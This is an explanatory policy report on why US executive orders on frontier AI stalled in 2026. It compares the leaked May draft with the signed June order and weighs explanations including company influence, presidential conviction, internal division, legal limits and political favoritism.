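# Why US executive orders on AI stall: company influence, political alignment and the prospects for binding standards

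## What an executive order on AI can do, and the orders since 2023

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have made federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) largely through executive orders, because Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A president can direct the Treasury or the National Security Agency to start work within days, but can impose a duty on a private company only where a statute or the Constitution grants that power.

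In 2026 several White House plans to oversee frontier models stalled. President Trump pulled an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, the day of the planned signing, and signed a weaker version on 2 June. A plan for an industry-funded regulator stalled in August. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Observers disagree about why the stronger plans failed, and about whether a company's standing with the president changes how the government treats it. Both questions matter for the prospects of binding standards, meaning legal requirements on companies, backed by penalties or other enforcement.

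### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but hardly anyone disputes that he has that power. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces, or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

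The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep production going through a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Courts now mostly follow a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power depends on Congress's position. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where events may count for more than legal theory. A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress, as Truman did. Congress had considered seizure as a way to settle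 labor disputes, rejected it and set up other procedures.

Much then depends on how broadly Congress wrote the statute. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court upheld Trump's limits on entry from certain countries because immigration law lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whenever he finds their entry detrimental to the national interest, and for as long as he thinks necessary. Richards notes that courts also give presidents more leeway on national security and foreign affairs than on purely domestic matters. Orders on AI can fall into either category, which affects how much leeway courts give them.

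Executive orders do not by themselves bind the public, including companies, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court*. They generally direct officials to act, and those officials must still follow the statutes that govern their agencies. A president also generally cannot displace state law by order alone, a limit that the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, stressed in its commentary on Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

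### Drafting, stalling and revocation

The formal procedure comes from a 1962 order by President John F. Kennedy. A draft goes first to the Office of Management and Budget, which circulates it to interested agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then reviews its form and legality, and the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors. Richards reports that in practice agencies argue over the exact wording, commonly through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. The White House Staff Secretary makes sure that the relevant people around the president support the draft, and sends it to him with a memo on any remaining disagreements. Presidents seldom take part before that point. They can also skip the procedure without legal consequence, and have done so for important orders.

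Until the president signs it, a draft has no legal force, and an order can stall in three ways:

- The president postpones it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described how the White House had gone as far as inviting top AI executives before it abruptly put off the draft of 21 May (the May draft).
- Officials weaken it before he signs. The order of 2 June (the June order) cut the period for early government access to new models from 90 days to 30, as Semafor reported in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).
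- Officials draft an order and the president never signs it. The plan for an industry-funded regulator comes closest to this kind.

The same text can stall twice: Trump postponed the May draft and then signed it in weaker form.

A signed order stays in force after the president leaves office, but a successor can revoke it immediately and without consulting anyone by signing another. Richards gives the example of a rule on union membership notices in federal contractors' workplaces. George H. W. Bush imposed it in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Congress can end such a cycle by writing an order into statute. It can also nullify an order that rests on power Congress delegated.

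### Reports under Biden, voluntary access under Trump

Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order (EO) 14110, shows how far a president can go when he has a statute to rely on. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.2 he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", broadly the powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security. The reports had to cover the training of a model and the security around it, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

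Biden used the Defense Production Act as his authority, a Korean War-era law that lets the president steer private industry for national defense. The order does not name the provision. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* identifies it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024.

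This legal duty was narrow. Commerce could demand safety test results, but section 705 gave it no power to make a company change a model or hold back its release. Mercatus Center researchers still argued that Biden had overreached, since earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. The Institute for Law & AI memo called the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but conceded that Biden's use of section 705 was unusual. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, the last of them on AI in 1994, whereas Biden wanted continuing reports. The power was also temporary, since Congress had last renewed the Act in 2019, and only until September 2025.

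Tech groups threatened to challenge EO 14110, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. Trump revoked it first, along with other Biden orders, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and so ended the duty to report.

Trump's June order, EO 14409, places no duty on developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the text of the order, gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers who join may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Another clause rules out reading this as authority for mandatory licensing. The word "binding" in the order refers to directives on the cyber defense of the civilian agencies' own computer systems.

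The two orders also differ in what the government gets. Section 4.2 required companies to hand over information but did not give the government access to their models. The June order lets the government examine the models if the developer agrees. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not say what happens to a company that declines, which could leave agencies room to create incentives for taking part. It also warns developers that voluntary standards may later become requirements for government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the opposite risk, that the framework will have gaps if major developers stay out or agencies define the covered models too narrowly.

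### Why licensing would probably need a statute

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before building or releasing a model. The Institute for Law & AI memo reviewed eleven groups of existing powers and concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, development and release would "almost certainly require new legislation".

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the president power to license AI. Title I purports to let him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, so in theory he could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met licensing conditions. The memo calls that an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the companion power over contract priorities to get more masks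 and ventilators made, which is very different from blocking a product. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine is another obstacle, because it requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic or political significance. Even a licensing statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which probably protects some of what models contain and produce.

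The government can also restrict AI companies through export control law, as the Trump administration did ten days after the June order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in Commerce's letter, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a regulation that lets Commerce inform an individual company that it needs a license for specific exports.

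*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found this legal framework plausible on its face but doubted its reach. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to such use. Rozenshtein argued that Congress will have to supply meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

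The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, takes a harsher view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, then waited for clearance before a broad release in July. The think tank considers this licensing in practice, without explicit authority from Congress. The episode is fair evidence that the government can get companies to do things the June order does not require. But companies under such pressure have no published standard to meet, so this is still some way from a binding standard.

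### How Mythos put oversight on the agenda

For more than a year, the second Trump administration had been removing rules. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. The plan came out on 23 July 2025. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, three orders came with it, covering ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, faster approval of data centers, and exports of American AI. Trump signed the order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025.

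In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could, when a user directed it to, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix yet) in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also chain several flaws into one attack. Anthropic restricted access to trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, under a program called Project Glasswing. The group grew by another 150 organizations on the day of the June order, Fortune (2026) reported. Federal agencies had to scramble for access like everyone else. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the risk to their sector. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. The problem for officials was that a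 private company had decided who could use such a tool, and that the next developer might not restrict access at all.

### The offices and people involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, was already testing models by agreement with developers before the June order. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CSIS therefore sees the June order largely as an extension of existing practice to more agencies. The order does not mention CAISI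 by name and gives its parent institute only a consulting role.

Other offices received the stronger roles. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, leads a new clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find and fix software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy under Sean Cairncross, consults on both tasks. Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, also consults on the framework for frontier models. CSIS doubted these choices because much of the government's technical knowledge is in the offices that the lead agencies only consult.

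In the weeks after the Mythos announcement, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, floated a licensing approach modeled on the approval of new medicines. David Sacks was still White House Special Advisor for AI and Crypto in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). By June, NOTUS was calling him the president's former AI czar, though he was still taking part in the debate.

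### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

In August 2026, separately from that month's stalled plan for an industry-funded regulator, officials met AI companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The government kept the framework private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The accord followed in September, and on the same day Trump signed an unrelated order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The deadlines in the last row of the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

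| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs EO 14110 | Executive order |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes EO 14110 through EO 14148 | Executive order |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs EO 14179 | Executive order |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan | Policy plan with three orders |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs EO 14365, against state AI laws | Executive order |
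| 21 May 2026 | Trump pulls the May draft | Unsigned draft |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the June order, EO 14409 | Executive order |
| August 2026 | The plan for an industry-funded regulator stalls | Proposal |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Voluntary commitments |
| 3 December 2026 | The six companies accept deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Voluntary commitments |

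## Rival explanations of why the orders stall

Observers have blamed the stalled plans on a few powerful company executives, the beliefs of the president and his advisers, and quarrels among officials. Another possible cause is legal, since an executive order can require so little of companies. Several of these explanations can be true of the same event. An executive who phones the president may be reinforcing an opinion the president already holds, and may succeed only because nobody had settled the matter beforehand. But the explanations differ about what would have happened without the call, and therefore about what to expect from the next plan.

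### Company influence

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS wrote after the June order that the delay and the softer text supported what many people already believed, that leading tech executives have "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch and can hold up or approve White House directives. They also thought that AI developers, rather than the government, were shaping the policy debate.

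Görgen (2026) makes the case more strongly in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, arguing that cabinet officials had negotiated the May draft, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks undid it overnight because they had direct personal access to the president. Görgen adds that Musk's AI laboratory stood to gain from the order's collapse. Musk denies any part in it, and PYMNTS quoted him as saying that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign.

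The industry was divided, however. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the voluntary review, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). So the influence must belong to particular people with access to Trump, who could block what rival companies and several senior officials were ready to accept.

Sacks's call can be read as company influence or as advice to the president, depending on whether one sees him mainly as an investor or as an adviser. He founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He had left his post as AI czar in March but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

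If company influence is the main cause, the edits should mainly affect clauses that require time or money from the objecting companies, while clauses that burden only agencies should remain. Stalled plans should resume once those companies drop their objections. If a plan stalled even though the same companies supported it, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### When influence becomes regulatory capture

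Regulatory capture means steering public rules toward the interests of the industry they govern and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture".

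Stigler argued that because the state can coerce people and companies can't, an industry with enough political power will want the state to coerce on its behalf. Control over who may enter the market is worth more to the industry than cash subsidies, because new companies would enter and take a share of the subsidies. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

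Stigler's theory predicts that established AI companies will welcome licensing. This gives reason to suspect that the companies that favored the May draft wanted to limit competition, since a large developer can bear a government review more easily than a newcomer can. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon are wary of rules that would reduce competition for the leading AI companies, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

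Yet the companies accused of stopping the draft wanted less regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or removed at the public's expense. A critic who doesn't first say what the public interest required could therefore call the same order capture whether or not the president signed it.

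Carpenter and Moss ask for exactly that. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it "consistently or repeatedly" directs the rules away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
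- show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence of motive does not meet this standard, and neither does evidence of benefit, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have since cited the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

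Evidence of access has similar limits. A phone call to the president shows that a company's owner could reach him, and perhaps what the owner wanted. It doesn't show whether the president would have signed without the call, or whether signing would have served the public better. A single cancelled order also doesn't meet the "consistently or repeatedly" part of the definition of capture. And Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it through elections than when an agency does it alone, so capture is harder to prove when an elected president openly refuses to regulate.

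*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a much broader definition of capture from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which special interests capture the state whenever they affect its intervention in any form. By that definition, nearly all successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying for stricter rules. The article gives good reasons to expect capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials turn to developers for expertise they lack. But those conditions were present all year, including when Trump signed the June order.

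### Conviction

Trump told reporters on 21 May that his reason was that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". On this account, nobody had to pressure Trump, because the callers were reminding him of what he already thought.

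Sacks holds the most developed version of the belief. According to Kahn, he is convinced that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and delay the benefits of AI while the country is in what may be an existential race with China. When Mythos alarmed other officials, Sacks said on television that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months. He concluded that the government should harden American systems and leave American companies unconstrained. By that reasoning, a rule that slowed American releases would weaken the country's defenses without slowing its attackers.

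Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management and co-chairs the task force on AI that Trump set up in the fall, told Curi that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it that have unintended consequences. Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law severe enough to rival traditional oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulatory agency could be captured by AI companies or by professions whose income AI threatens, such as law, teaching and medicine.

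The changes between the May draft and the June order fit this explanation fairly well. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the draft's 90-day access period, noting that developers had released six models in a recent three-month period. In a post, Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because AI labs could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). He also said that officials had agreed to cover only models with a real jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and to leave out routine updates, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. Sacks had objected to delay, and he endorsed the text after it changed on that point. But delay also costs companies money, so the same edit fits company influence.

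Conviction does not explain the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI well, since a president who refused on principle to slow American companies would have imposed neither. It better explains the conduct of Sacks, who objected in public. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning about Trump's pro-innovation strategy: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

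If Trump's convictions are the main reason the orders stall, clauses that slow AI releases should disappear whichever company they burden, and he should reject them even when nobody calls him about them. He should also turn down plans that leading companies want.

### Would voluntary review become licensing?

Sacks argued against the May draft by telling Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory, according to Politico's reporting as Kahn relays it. He raised this concern even though the draft expressly denied any authority for mandatory licensing.

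It is reasonable to worry that a voluntary review could become mandatory. To run one, the government must decide which models are dangerous enough to examine, build the tests, train the staff and choose the trusted partners who see a model early. Once these are in place, a company that stays out looks reckless to customers and officials, and a later president would only have to make participation compulsory. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, argued that the June order was already mandatory in practice, despite its disclaimer.

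The prediction has two weaknesses. First, a later president would still need a statute to make review a legal duty, so the change would be harder than Sacks suggested, although officials could get much of the same effect through contracts and export controls. Second, agencies were still designing the voluntary framework when the government restrained Anthropic and OpenAI in June, so that pressure did not grow out of a voluntary program.

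Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concede much of the case against the draft order. Companies that take part release their models later than rivals that don't. CAISI might lack the staff to review every model in time. Secret tests and hand-picked partners let officials favor some companies over others, and a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. Frazier and Rozenshtein still think these drawbacks are worth accepting, because cancelling the order left in place what Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which officials still get access through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

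Their main reply is that, without a settled procedure, the White House would probably overreach after a disaster. If someone used a newly released model to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, for example, it would have to improvise under intense political pressure. They argue that the choice is between careful rules that companies can contest now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later.

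Within five weeks of the cancelled signing, the government had restricted two leading companies, though no attack had prompted it. By 29 June some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The June restrictions weaken the assumption that a president who signs no rules will leave companies alone, but they do not refute Sacks, who opposed them too.

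### Internal division

Frazier and Rozenshtein give more weight to the lack of a process than to the people who called. The White House had no reliable way to work through disagreements about frontier models, so policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They argue that Sacks could derail the order with one call because the officials who had negotiated it had no settled decision to defend.

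Officials disagreed about who should test AI models, how quickly to act and what form oversight should take. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading model testing through CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in private that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). After Kevin Hassett compared the planned system to drug approval, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Yet Görgen counts Wiles among the officials who saw Mythos as a national security emergency, so even people who wanted some oversight disagreed about its form. *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) summarizes a Politico account in which two senior officials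 said the West Wing had three main camps.

People also kept changing jobs. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that by mid-June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the AI agenda, was preparing to leave. The disputes continued after these changes. In September, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Axios, 2026) described tension between the Commerce Department and the White House's technology policy office. In October, Curi still found Bessent and Wiles encouraging some oversight, with Sacks and Michael on the other side.

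Kupor disputes how much this matters. He told Curi that people in Washington have different views, but that there is "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. People can agree on that aim and still argue for months over which agency tests a model.

If division is the main cause, orders should change mostly in the clauses that assign work to agencies, which companies have little reason to care about. Plans should stall even without company opposition. The last person to speak to the president should have a lot of influence, whether or not that person comes from a company. Better coordination should also reduce the stalling. Trump's task force has 120 days to do its work, and officials expect one of its members, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and new AI czar, to bring cohesion. If orders keep stalling once one person can settle disputes, this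 explanation becomes much weaker.

### Limited legal power

Görgen comes closest to a legal explanation when he criticizes Hassett's comparison of AI model review with the Food and Drug Administration. Congress created that agency, and it works under a public statute, but no act of Congress established the review of AI models. The Supreme Court's 1952 steel decision implies that, without such an act, a president generally needs a company's consent to examine its model.

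A company that may decline to join a review can in effect set its terms, because the government gains more from a 30-day review that every leading developer joins than from a 90-day review that nobody joins. Officials who understand this will cut a draft down to what companies will accept, even if no executive calls the president. Sacks's praise for the 30-day period fits this explanation, since he stressed that the labs could now comply.

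The June order's division of duties also fits this explanation, because the tasks and deadlines described in Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* fall on agencies.

A shortage of legal power explains weak drafts much better than cancelled ones. The May draft was already voluntary for companies, so the shortage gave Trump no reason to cancel it. The administration also hadn't used all the power it had. Trump had ended Biden's reporting requirement for companies without replacing it, and the export controls on Anthropic show that officials could find legal authority when they wanted to restrict a company.

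If the law is the main constraint, orders should use binding language only where a statute supports it, and their other terms should match what companies will agree to. A plan that companies accept should go ahead. Accounts of the drafting should include lawyers' objections, and stronger orders should follow soon after Congress passes a new statute.

### Political alignment

A separate claim is that the government gives better terms to companies in favor with the president and worse terms to critics. This could be true even if loyalty had nothing to do with why the orders stalled. Company influence could also stall the orders while the government treated every company alike.

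In June, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Kahn had described a possible example in May. Tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. Yet, according to press reports, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos and did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to its own model.

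In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), Wiles had already written that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity. The difference could also have innocent explanations. Mythos came first and was somewhat more capable, and officials may have been learning as they went. OpenAI also faced a delay within weeks. Anthropic's chief executive met officials in the West Wing even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

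Researchers can test whether the government treats AI companies according to their conduct or their loyalty to the president by comparing companies that behave alike but differ in their standing with the president, or by comparing two periods in which one company's standing changes but its conduct does not. Conduct here means what a model can do, how well the company secures it and whether the company cooperates with testing. If treatment depends on conduct, similar models should face similar restrictions. If it depends on loyalty, restrictions should ease after a donation or a reconciliation and tighten after public criticism. Some cases will be hard to classify because officials can call a company's refusal of a government demand a security problem, while the company can call the government's response punishment.

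### What each explanation predicts

Company influence, conviction and internal division could each explain the cancelled signing in May, so it is a poor test of them. Plans that prominent companies supported are a better test. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick, among those who favored a "FINRA for frontier-AI", modeled on the industry-funded body that oversees US securities brokers. The administration circulated a draft order for such a body, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Support from one leading company was evidently not enough, though other companies may have objected.

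| Explanation | Clauses that change | Who speaks to the president last | Plans that leading companies support | Treatment of individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company influence | Those that cost the objecting companies time or money | An executive or investor with a stake in the outcome | Go ahead, unless a company with better access objects | Better for companies with access |
| Conviction | Those that slow releases, whichever company they burden | Makes little difference | Stall if they would slow releases | The same for all American developers |
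| Internal division | Those that decide which agency leads | Decides the outcome, whether from a company or an agency | Stall while agencies disagree | Erratic, depending on the official in charge |
| Limited legal power | Those that would bind companies without a statute | Makes little difference | Go ahead in voluntary form | Depends on which statutes apply to a company's conduct |
| Political alignment (separate claim) | Those that affect favored companies or critics | An ally of the president | Depends on which companies support them | Follows loyalty when conduct is similar |

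## What the leaked May draft and the signed June order say

Politico published the May draft on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump declined to sign it. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text, which came from a source familiar with the negotiations. The signed order appeared in the Federal Register on 5 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called it "nearly identical" to the leak, and a line-by-line comparison confirms this, so the leak was almost certainly genuine.

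Only two edits to the draft go beyond wording. The signed order cuts the maximum period of early government access from 90 days to 30. It also has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, give its advice through the Secretary of Commerce, while the draft named only the institute's director.

| Section | Subject | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose | Promote AI innovation and security by working with companies | Same |
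| 2(a)–(c) | Government networks | Agencies have 30 days to strengthen cyber defenses | Same |
| 2(d) | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it within 30 days; companies join voluntarily | Same |
| 2(e)–(f) | Grants and hiring | Agencies look for grant money and expand cybersecurity hiring | Same |
| 3, opening | Advice from NIST | From its director | From the Secretary of Commerce, through the director |
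| 3(a) | Benchmark | Classified; the NSA director decides which models count | Same |
| 3(b) | Early access | Voluntary, for up to 90 days | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| 3(c) | Licensing | Section 3 authorizes no mandatory licensing | Same |
| 4 | Crime | Prosecutors give priority to AI-assisted hacking | Same |
| 5 | General provisions | Existing agency powers stand; nobody gains a right to sue | Same |

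### The clauses that stayed the same

Trump said he pulled the draft because it might get in the way of America's lead in AI. Yet the draft opened by crediting that lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the order he signed twelve days later contains the same sentence. The rest of the purpose section acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns and promises to work with companies to address them.

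Most of the tasks that follow concern the government's own computers. The Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) had 30 days to prioritize the defense of the networks they oversee. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, also had 30 days to issue directives that civilian agencies must obey. CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

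The clearinghouse in section 2(d) is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws by preventing duplicate scans, confirming that reported flaws are real, and deciding which fixes come first. Several organizations may be scanning the same software at once, and maintainers can't fix every flaw immediately. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it unclear why the Treasury would run the clearinghouse when CISA and NIST exist. They suggested that the reason might be Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

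Section 3(a) defines a "covered frontier model" only by a procedure. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Neither version specifies a capability or score that would put a model over the threshold.

Biden's administration had used a public threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. A developer can calculate a model's total before training begins. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* why this total is still a poor measure of danger. A company can keep a model just under the threshold, better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and cheap additional training can give a finished model new abilities.

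A direct test of ability avoids those problems, but a developer who doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it. De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades, using classified assessment methods alongside published limits on things like encryption key length.

### From 90 days to 30

Both versions count the access period back from the day a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many summaries, including Gizmodo's introduction to the leaked text, count it back from the wider release. Partners use the model before the public gets it, and neither version limits how long that stage lasts, so a developer could complete a 30-day review and still be months away from a public launch.

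The number of days in each text is also a maximum, so a developer and the government could have agreed on a one-week review under either. But a developer can't enforce the maximum in court, because section 5(c) bars anyone from using the order to claim a right against the government. If a review ran past 30 days, the company could only complain or release the model anyway.

So between May and June officials gave up as much as 60 days of access to each covered model. The texts can't show who secured the change. A company eager to launch, a president who dislikes delay or an official worried that nobody would join could have asked for it. The drafters may also have started at 90 days expecting to come down. If Trump objected to the wording, the shorter period must have satisfied him, because so little else changed. He may just as easily have changed his mind for reasons that the text doesn't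 reflect.

The unchanged clauses offer better evidence on two of the rival explanations. If a quarrel over agency roles had been the main obstacle, the assignment of tasks should have changed, but the same agencies lead every task. The only trace of such a quarrel is the Commerce Secretary's place in the consultations, a small gain for a department that had wanted to lead model testing. A shortage of legal power doesn't explain the edits well either, because the draft was voluntary and so contained no duty on companies for government lawyers to remove.

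### Press reports that the draft would have compelled companies

The draft text that Gizmodo printed called the framework voluntary in section 3(b), and its licensing clause, section 3(c), is word for word the same in the signed order. That clause bars any reading of section 3 as authority for a compulsory license, advance clearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a new AI model. The draft therefore contradicts The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, which described it as proposing "90-day mandatory testing", and Defense One (2026), which presented the bar on licensing as part of the new version.

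The leaked draft, the known text closest to the cancelled signing, would not have required any company to submit a model. Officials may have circulated stricter outlines earlier in the spring, but the leak contains only one version.

For legal authority, both versions refer only generally to the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Neither cites a statute that could support mandatory licensing, a gap Just Security noted in the signed order.

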